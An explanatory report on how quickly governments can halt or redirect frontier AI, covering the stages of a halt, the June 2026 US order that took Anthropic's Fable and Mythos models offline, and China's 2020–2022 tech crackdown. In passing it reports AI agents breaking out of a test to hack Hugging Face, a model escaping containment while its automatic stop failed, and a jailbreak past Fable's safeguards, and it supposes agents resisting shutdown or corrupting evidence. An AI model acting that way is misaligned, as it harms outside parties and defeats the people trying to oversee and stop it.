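# How quickly governments can halt or redirect frontier AI in an emergency

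## What is an emergency AI pause, and what has to happen before one takes effect?

An emergency AI pause is a government's temporary halt to some frontier AI activity, imposed within hours to weeks in response to an urgent danger. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building them. A pause can cover public use of one finished model, the training of the next one, or research across a country's whole AI industry. Different people control these activities in different places, so a power to stop one may be useless against another.

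Emergency pauses became a practical question on 12 June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from all users. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked for a slower pace in July (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*), and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea in September (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Slowing down by agreement differs from an emergency stop because the company chooses when to slow down and what to leave running.

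### How a frontier model is made, stored and run

A model starts as a very large set of more or less random numbers. In the first phase of training, a computer program makes the model predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Much of the next phase, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model, a process called inference.

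Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, mostly in data centres, while running the model may take only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers have drafted proposals for an international halt. Barnett also puts the weights of the largest open-weight models, those whose developers have published the weights, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government trying to stop a model therefore has to find a few very large sites before training is finished, or account for every copy of the weights afterwards.

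Several parties control the steps between the chips and the user. The developer designs the training run, holds the weights and usually decides who gets an account. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which offer models or applications built on them to end users. One company can be developer, provider and deployer at once. The chips may belong to the developer, to a cloud company that rents them out, or to a third firm that leases them to either. In each case, an electricity supplier powers them.

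The developer, cloud company and electricity supplier can each stop AI work, but with different precision. The developer can cancel a single training job. A cloud company can cut off a customer's machines, though it may not know whether they were training a model or answering the public's questions. An electricity supplier can cut power to a whole site, including the machines of customers who have nothing to do with AI, but it may have to wait for batteries and backup generators to run down. The further the intervention is from the developer, the more harmless work it stops. But cloud companies and electricity suppliers can act without the developer's cooperation. Perez proposes an emergency power over infrastructure partly because a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. None of these measures is enough to stop an open-weight model, because people who have copies can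 run them on their own machines.

### Access halt, training halt, sector halt and redirection

An access halt stops some or all users from using a finished model. The clearest example is Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June. According to the company, the unpublished order suspended access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access for everyone and left the weights in place.

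A training halt stops the computation that creates or improves a model, and people using the company's products might not notice it. OpenAI has imposed two on itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and says that its largest planned run remained on hold. A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It covered training, evaluation and the use of the most capable models with tools, but ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept working, as the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

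A training halt that forbade only the start of large new runs would let a developer go on improving a model it already had. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restrictions on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government would need.

A sector halt binds every developer in a country and covers research and the use of models inside the companies. It extends this far because a model able to do AI research could speed up its developer's progress through inference alone, with no large training run for an inspector to find. The best-developed example, a regime that Barnett describes, is still a proposal. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that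 makes AI more capable in general. The plan falls short of a complete sector halt because existing models could keep running if they were not themselves dangerous.

Redirection means ordering an industry to put its people and machines to different work, rather than just to stop. Companies have done this on a small scale by choice. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, 北京商报 reported, and OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August pause, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). To redirect an unwilling company, a government would have to specify the new work as well as forbid the old, and would need the legal power to do both.

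### The stages of the time to halt

The time to halt runs from the first credible alarm until someone confirms that the activity has stopped. It has five stages, and the activity ends with the fourth.

- **Detection:** someone establishes what is happening and gets the news to a person who can act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days, by Perez's account, to trace it to its own agents.
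- **Decision:** officials conclude that the evidence justifies a stop. Perez separates three questions here: who may stop what, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. If the law has not answered them, officials and companies will argue about them while the danger continues.
- **Order:** lawyers turn the decision into an instrument with legal force, and somebody delivers it to the right company.
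- **Compliance:** engineers close accounts, cancel jobs or disconnect machines.
- **Verification:** someone other than the company confirms the stop. For an access halt this can be as simple as trying to use the model. For a training halt inspectors need to see inside the data centre. As a last resort, Barnett suggests, states could power chips off and let inspectors from rival states check them, at the price of all the useful work those chips were doing. Inspectors may have no way to confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

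A hypothetical case shows how the stages add up. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model in training can break into the control systems of power stations. In the first version, the country has no agreed procedure, and ministers, agencies and the company dispute the evidence for three months. In the second, the same dispute takes place, and the company also has no quick way to stop the training run. In the third, the law already specifies which official decides and what evidence is enough.

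| Stage | No procedure, fast switch | No procedure, slow switch | Procedure in place, fast switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Decision | 90 days | 90 days | 12 hours |
| Order | 2 days | 2 days | 2 hours |
| Compliance | 5 minutes | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Verification | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| **Total** | **99 days, 5 minutes** | **100 days** | **7 days, 14 hours, 5 minutes** |

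When the decision takes three months, the five-minute switch saves about one day in a hundred, while settling the procedure beforehand saves more than ninety days. The switch matters more once the decision is quick, because a 24-hour shutdown would lengthen the third version by roughly an eighth. In practice, the stages can overlap. Lawyers can draft an order while ministers are still arguing, and a frightened company may stop before it is ordered to.

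A limit on training that was strict enough on the day of the alarm could also be too loose by the time it took effect three months later. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a steady rate, that requirement would fall by between about a quarter and two thirds over 99 days, compared with 2 to 8 per cent over the roughly seven and a half days of the third version.

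Having a way to stop something does not ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and caught his clothing in the steps. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders pass the man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though no one needed permission to press it. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

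Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had coded independently, and found no stop in about four fifths of them. Where someone could have intervened, what was missing was mostly clear authority in cases of informational, economic or social harm, such as fraud or deepfakes, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. These are mainly everyday incidents, so they are weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave in a crisis, but they suggest that a better off-switch would not be enough on its own.

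Compliance is sometimes the slowest stage. When one of OpenAI's models escaped its restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Compliance took almost nine tenths of the total time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene.

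OpenAI's August rules show one way to shorten that decision. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the work. A legislature could write a similar default into law, though a false alarm that halts a national industry does far more harm than one that interrupts a single experiment.

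### How long a halt lasts and what ends it

A restart condition states what a developer must show or do before a halted activity may resume. A fixed date is the simplest kind, but it may arrive before the danger has passed. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition, which a government's emergency order presumably would not allow.

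Restarts also tend to happen in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first restored a limited and more secure way of running code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, but a significant number stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better-protected systems, prioritizing safety work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It takes as its model the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in other dangerous industries, but concedes that making one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Perez surveyed forty existing AI governance instruments and found that seven contain binding requirements to stop, but none fully specifies when operation may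 resume.

How long a pause lasts also affects what a government has to halt. Barnett expects that restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research, because researchers would otherwise keep finding ways to do more with less compute. A two-week halt on training can let research continue, but if it were extended to a year on the same terms, it would probably become less effective.

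### Standing powers and emergency powers

A standing power lets a government stop an activity without passing a new law or declaring an emergency. An aviation regulator's power to ground an unsafe type of aircraft is a standing power, even when the regulator calls the document an emergency order. A government can use an emergency power only after it declares an emergency or finds that one exists. For instance, a U.S. president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat gains wide control over certain economic transactions.

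Standing and emergency powers differ mainly at the decision and order stages. With a standing power, officials can prepare the forms, name the responsible person and rehearse in advance. An emergency power may reach further, but someone must first declare an emergency, a political act with consequences well beyond AI, and then persuade a court that the power covers something its drafters may never have considered. If neither kind of power fits, the government must ask the legislature for a new law or ask the company to act voluntarily.

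Existing powers can also be poorly suited to an emergency pause. Perez finds that no American law written specifically for AI authorizes the government to halt a running system. The June order was fast because it used existing export controls. But those controls were designed to restrict what foreigners can obtain, and a dangerous training run inside the United States might not involve any foreigners.

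### What earlier emergencies can show

Governments have stopped aircraft, banks and factories, and dated records of those stops show how long officials argued, which obstacles delayed them and what else broke when the activity ceased. They also show that stopping can be dangerous. Shutting down a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to follow a sequence. Halting one train affects others along the line. Stopping an AI service that hospitals or banks depend on might cause similar problems.

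No precedent can establish that AI would behave like a car or a bank. A grounded aircraft stays on the ground, but someone could copy an AI model onto a portable drive. A train resists its brakes only through momentum, as Perez puts it, whereas a capable AI agent can work out how the mechanism meant to stop it operates and act against it. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests because engineers and managers had programmed them to, but an AI agent could corrupt the evidence officials rely on without being told to. That would slow detection and verification as well as compliance.

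Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down AI systems is technically fairly simple if the systems remain inside data centres, but they do not know whether it is feasible at all once a system has spread across large numbers of personal computers. Precedents are therefore most useful for estimating how long it takes to decide on a halt and order it, since people do that work in every industry. They are much less useful for estimating how long a halt would take if the AI system were resisting it.

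## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models about a day after officials heard that users could bypass the safeguards on one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. It took another two and a half weeks to get both models back.

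### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which Anthropic had built to refuse dangerous hacking requests. Mythos refused fewer of these requests, and only trusted organisations in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing could use it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than every other model and all but the most skilled people.

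Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor, partly because of a separate dispute with the Pentagon. In the spring, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the White House first threatened Anthropic with export controls around this time, though a source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the South Korean company without any threat. The National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials therefore already had export controls in mind when the alarm came.

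Researchers at Amazon who were testing Fable found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that Jassy tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

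Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable, one of them told Axios. At 1 p.m. Eastern Time, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at Anthropic. The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

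| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Release, 9 June | Amazon's warning, 11 June | About 2 days |
| Decision | Thursday evening | 1 p.m. Friday | 15 to 19 hours |
| Order | 1 p.m. | 5:21 p.m. | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Compliance | 5:21 p.m. | About 10 p.m. | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Both models barred | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| Fable still barred | 26 June | 30 June | 4 days |
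| Controls lifted, Fable not yet back | 30 June | 1 July | 1 day |

The figure for the decision assumes that the warning reached officials between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. on Thursday, 24 to 28 hours before the shutdown. If Jassy first gave the warning that morning, the gap was closer to 36 hours. Verification took almost no time, since anyone with an account could see that Fable was offline.

These officials had no settled procedure for stopping an AI model, yet they decided in less than a day, partly because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping the review saved time, but it also gave specialists elsewhere in government one less chance to examine Amazon's claims.

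### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It did not order the company to switch anything off. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg News story based on a copy of it, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A page from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) shows that members of Congress who wrote to the department understood it to be an is-informed letter, which is a private notice to one company that a named export now needs a licence, effective at once.

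Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the country (a "deemed export"). Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

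Business customers made compliance harder because many build AI models into internal tools and automated agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a deemed export could occur if a foreign employee used a controlled model indirectly through one of these. Checking each account holder's passport would have missed such cases. The order was already in force and prosecution was possible, so closing both models to everyone was the safest way to comply that evening. Lawyers dispute whether export law supports such an order.

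Officials got the result they had asked for at 1 p.m. partly because Anthropic had incomplete records of its users' nationalities. A developer with complete records could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans in the United States. Better identity checks, which governments might want for other reasons, would make an emergency stop ordered this way less complete.

### The dispute over the evidence

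Anthropic says the bypass was narrow. In June, the company described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

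Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions network defenders would ask. But Anthropic had supplied the report and chosen her as its expert, and administration sources dismissed her as a partisan, so her opinion did little to settle the matter in Washington.

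Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the standard set by Mythos. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model could write the same exploit, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, and a small flaw in them could be an early sign of a larger one.

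Anthropic's comparison tests show what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, but they cannot rule out that someone else would get more. The company expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, though nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June. Still, the public evidence is thin grounds for an emergency halt, because the only specific technique anyone has described publicly looks minor and officials have released no evidence of anything worse.

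Accounts of each side's conduct also conflict. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said a prompt fix or a pause would have averted the order. Another official spoke of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also objected that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. People close to Anthropic say the government had explicitly approved the release, the company never refused to resolve the problem, and nobody had told it before the ultimatum that exporting Fable was a national security threat.

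Both stories could be partly true. Officials may have spent the morning discussing a jailbreak while Anthropic's staff thought they were having a technical argument, with nobody mentioning national security until 1 p.m. Almost all of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome. Neither side disputes that Anthropic thought the finding was minor, or that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not withdraw Fable until the letter came. If a procedure had defined what counted as a serious jailbreak, the two sides would at least have been arguing about the same test.

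### What changed before the models returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal.

The main fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers while a model is running and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests to Fable go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user is notified. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

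The government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for Lutnick, whose department restricted the model while the old safeguards were in place, though a very strong safeguard can still have a flaw worth fixing. It is unclear how much say the testers had. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who claimed that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the affair.

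Mythos came back before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list included more than 100 US institutions. The government was now approving organisations by name instead of restricting people by nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable stayed offline.

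On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security problems itself, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Anthropic said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. It also promised to give officials early access to future models that advance national security capabilities, along with computing power for the government's own tests.

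Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the published extracts contain no technical condition for restarting the models. While the models were offline, the two sides had to work out what repair would be sufficient, which helps explain why the restrictions lasted roughly sixteen times as long as the decision and shutdown together. In a false alarm, most of the damage would occur during this period. A government could more easily justify stopping a model on weak evidence if the halt lapsed unless independent testers confirmed the danger within, say, three days.

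### GPT-5.6, Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

OpenAI accepted restrictions on its next model without receiving a comparable order. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but said it had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release twelve days later, on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

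Delaying a release is easier than withdrawing a model, because nobody depends on an unreleased model yet. OpenAI also knew what had just happened to its rival Anthropic. The think tank argues that this made the request voluntary "in name only". One person familiar with Anthropic's case similarly told Axios that the result was a de facto licensing regime.

Only weeks before, the president had on paper ruled out any such regime in Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, which set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The White House had called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start, after a former adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns that voluntary review could turn into licensing, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). That paper analysed a leaked draft and discussed a review window of 90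 days. The June order allowed 30 days and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Under one clause of the order, nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. The Center for American Progress calls the directive issued ten days later a stark contradiction of that clause. This is fair as a description of policy but less clear as law, because the clause limits what officials can do under that section of the order. Lutnick acted under export controls instead, and a clause like this does little to restrain a government that has another power available.

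Officials finished the detailed rules for the review by 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what they contained or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the planned exemption for these models a few days later, after a meeting with technology companies. If the exemption took effect, the review would miss some of the models that are hardest to withdraw later.

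The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text of the government's pre-release review framework, the names of its participants and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the government's index of the withheld documents, which lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. It also lists 28 messages, sent to AI laboratories between 25 June and 17 September, that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. That is about one message every three days, so officials were evidently doing this regularly. The record that the government cites for its legal authority is a draft executive order from May.

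The public therefore does not know which models the review covers or whether a developer can appeal. Nor does it know whether the framework provides for withdrawing a model after release or governs only the period before. Most recently, on 4 December, the White House said that AI companies had agreed to set minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

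### Why the shutdown was quick

Much of the speed came from circumstances that another emergency might lack. The person raising the alarm could reach a cabinet member by phone. Officials were already considering export controls, and the Commerce Department could impose them without waiting for other agencies. Anthropic had not published the weights, so closing its own service and those of its cloud partners was enough to stop public use. If it had published them on 9 June, people would have had three days to make copies.

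Anthropic also obeyed, taking the models down the same evening even though it publicly called the order a misunderstanding. It had filed for a stock market listing that month, and a public dispute with the Commerce Department could have frightened investors. A company that went to court first, or a foreign company with no US staff or assets, might have kept its service running for much longer.

The June letter halted access to the models, and export controls need not affect a training run inside the United States, so we can't use the episode to estimate how long it would take to stop one. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost the right to use either model for two weeks, which may have slowed some research. But their American colleagues could carry on, and nobody outside the company could see what they were doing.

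The government also had to stop only one company. Jassy had told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern, not just Anthropic's, but Lutnick's letter covered only Anthropic. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would in effect halt all new releases. Officials could perhaps have sent similar letters to its rivals that Friday, since such a letter has to contain little more than the names of a company and a product. They would then have had to negotiate with every company at the same time, and at least one would probably have asked why it should switch off its models before the others did.

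## How fast did China act against its technology companies in 2020–2022?

From late 2020 to mid-2022, the Chinese government restricted many of its largest technology companies, sometimes within days of the event that prompted the restrictions. Officials stopped what would then have been the largest share sale on record, kept the leading ride-hailing service from signing up new customers for 18 months, and ended most for-profit school tutoring. They mainly targeted platform companies, whose apps and websites connect buyers with sellers, passengers with drivers, or borrowers with lenders. Unlike the US order of June 2026, the campaign covered several industries at once.

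### The main actions and how long each took

| Action | Trigger | Effect | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group's share sale | Jack Ma's speech, 24 October 2020 | Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, 3 November 2020 | 10 days |
| Alibaba's exclusivity terms | Investigation opened, December 2020 | Fine and order to stop, 10 April 2021 | Under 4 months |
| Didi's new sign-ups | New York listing, 30 June 2021 | Regulator stopped sign-ups, 2 July 2021 | 2 days |
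| Didi's fine | Investigation opened, 2 July 2021 | Fine, 21 July 2022 | 384 days |
| For-profit tutoring | No single public event | Rules announced, 24 July 2021 | Unclear |
| Minors' online gaming | State newspaper article, 3 August 2021 | Limits announced, 30 August 2021 | 27 days |
| New game licences | No announcement | No approvals from late July 2021 to April 2022 | Unclear |

These intervals start with a public trigger, so they leave out most of the time officials spent making up their minds.

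Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the Alipay payment service and arranged small loans. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $37 billion, according to Kwan's *Tightening Regulation of Private Enterprises in China*. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded both companies, told a conference in Shanghai that international banking rules put too much weight on controlling risk and that banks had a pawnshop mentality. Senior financial officials held an emergency meeting about a week later. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and other Ant executives, and that night two of them published draft rules for online lending. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing there on 3 November, and Ant postponed its Hong Kong listing.

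The draft rules gave the exchange a reason to act because it could cite them as a significant change in the regulatory environment, even though they were only a proposal. Officials did not have to pass a law or go to court. Ant was carrying the risk on only about 2 per cent of the small loans it arranged, while banks and investors funded the rest. The draft would have required it to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan it made jointly with a bank, so it would have needed far more capital and made less profit.

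The Didi case began earlier than the table shows. A few weeks before the New York listing, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, feared foreigners might get access to Didi's data and urged the company to wait and check its data security. Didi listed anyway and raised $4.4 billion. Within days, the CAC opened a security review, barred Didi from registering new users and made app stores remove its app. Passengers who already had accounts could still book rides. On 5 July the CAC opened reviews of two freight apps and a recruitment site, whose owners had also listed in the United States in June.

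Alibaba's case took longer because it followed the usual course of an antitrust investigation. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) found that Alibaba had made merchants choose between its sites and its rivals' sites. It ordered the company to stop and fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019. SAMR published its legal reasoning in detail, whereas the CAC gave only a brief explanation when it fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, notes in The Wire China that the CAC cited misconduct going back to 2015, six years before the relevant law came out.

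The tutoring rules came closest to halting a sector, although they ended a line of business and did not restrict the underlying technology. The central offices of the Communist Party and the government required companies that tutored children in elementary and junior high school to register as non-profits, and banned them from raising money on the stock market. Kwan links the rules to the government's wish to raise the birth rate by reducing the cost of bringing up children.

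In August 2021 a newspaper affiliated with the state news agency Xinhua called online games "spiritual opium". Twenty-seven days later the publishing regulator barred game companies from serving minors except between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. It also approved no new games for more than eight months, without announcing a freeze. Existing games stayed online. An agency that has to approve each new product can stop releases by doing nothing, and a company then has no order to challenge.

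### Why officials could act so quickly

In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang uses a five-part model to explain both the speed of China's action and the long delay before it.

In her account, a few leaders in Beijing can direct every ministry, but they are generalists with little time for any one industry, so they leave most decisions to specialised agencies. Because officials' careers depend on their superiors, the agencies have a strong reason to follow the leaders' current priorities. The leaders' legitimacy rests on economic growth, social stability and nationalism, and they change course when circumstances change. After growth slowed in 2008, they saw online platforms as a new source of growth, but they later put more emphasis on stability and the rivalry with the United States.

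In Zhang's model, each regulator concentrates on its own field and competes with the others for jurisdiction. An anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 has also made officials reluctant to try anything new for fear of making a mistake. Agencies therefore have little to gain from telling Beijing that a favoured industry is causing trouble, so the leadership is slow to learn of problems.

Chinese technology companies obey direct orders and rarely sue. Alibaba thanked the regulators after its fine. But companies work hard beforehand to get the treatment they want. Ant called itself a technology company to avoid banking rules, and well-connected investors lobbied privately for the platforms. Because censorship suppresses ordinary complaints, the public has to complain loudly to be heard. Delivery workers whose pay was late, for instance, turned to protests.

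The result is a long period of inaction followed by sudden, forceful action. While the leaders favour an industry, regulators leave it alone and its problems build up. Once a crisis reaches the leaders, every agency hurries to respond, and courts rarely restrain them. Zhang thinks Ma's speech brought the dispute to the leaders because it attacked the financial regulators so openly that they could no longer keep the matter to themselves. Xi Jinping personally stopped the share sale, according to a Wall Street Journal report that she cites. In the United States, by contrast, a federal judge threw out two antitrust cases against Facebook in June 2021, despite strong public pressure to restrain the company.

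A competing explanation gives more weight to a reorganisation of the state in March 2018. Until then, three agencies had shared antitrust enforcement, and separate commissions had supervised banks and insurers. The reform gave antitrust to the new SAMR, merged the two commissions, gave the central bank more influence over financial rules and raised the CAC to a body directly under the party's Central Committee. Fewer agencies could then block a decision, so each could act with less negotiation.

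The three biggest cases partly support this. Data security was the most centralised field, and the CAC acted against Didi quickly, harshly and with little explanation. SAMR had sole charge of antitrust but remained an ordinary government agency, and its case was the most careful of the three. Responsibility for finance was still divided. The securities regulator had approved Ant's listing in about two months because it wanted to raise investors' confidence, while the central bank was worried about Ant's lending. Better coordination between the two might have stopped the listing weeks earlier, instead of two days before it was due.

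But the reorganisation doesn't explain the timing, since more than two and a half years passed between the reform and the Ant decision. The state also stopped Ant's listing within ten days of Ma's speech, even though finance was the least centralised of the three fields. It seems more likely that the leaders' attention determined when the state acted, while the structure of the agencies affected how well they carried out the decision. The treatment of platform workers fits this reading, since responsibility for them remained scattered across agencies and signals from the leaders led to little enforcement.

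### The decision took years

Chinese officials had known about many of these problems for years. Alipay started in 2004 in a legal grey area, and the central bank did not issue rules for such services until 2010. Ride-hailing companies also operated without a clear legal basis until 2016. In its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020, the government called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to platforms (Zhang's translation).

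Most of the time it took to penalize Alibaba for its exclusivity terms passed before the investigation began. The company had been imposing the terms since 2013, according to court documents, and its rival JD.com complained to regulators in 2015 and sued in 2017. SAMR opened its case in December 2020. Officials therefore took around five years to decide that the complaint deserved an investigation, then less than four months, under a tenth of the total time from complaint to penalty, to investigate and impose the fine.

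Financial regulators were quicker to respond to Ant but did not stop its growth. In December 2017 they restricted the sale of securities backed by small loans, which Ant had used to fund its lending. Ant switched to joint loans with banks and kept expanding. Almost three years later, the regulators published the draft that stopped the share sale.

Officials spent some of this time preparing, which made the later orders faster. They began drafting two data protection laws in 2018, and in 2019 the cabinet published a policy agenda for platforms that outlined many of the measures to come. SAMR began studying competition among internet companies the same year. One specialist asked to assess the crackdown for Stanford University's DigiChina project (2023) argued that anyone who claimed not to have seen it coming "wasn't looking". Its intensity may have been a surprise, but several agencies already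 had a legal case or a draft rule ready.

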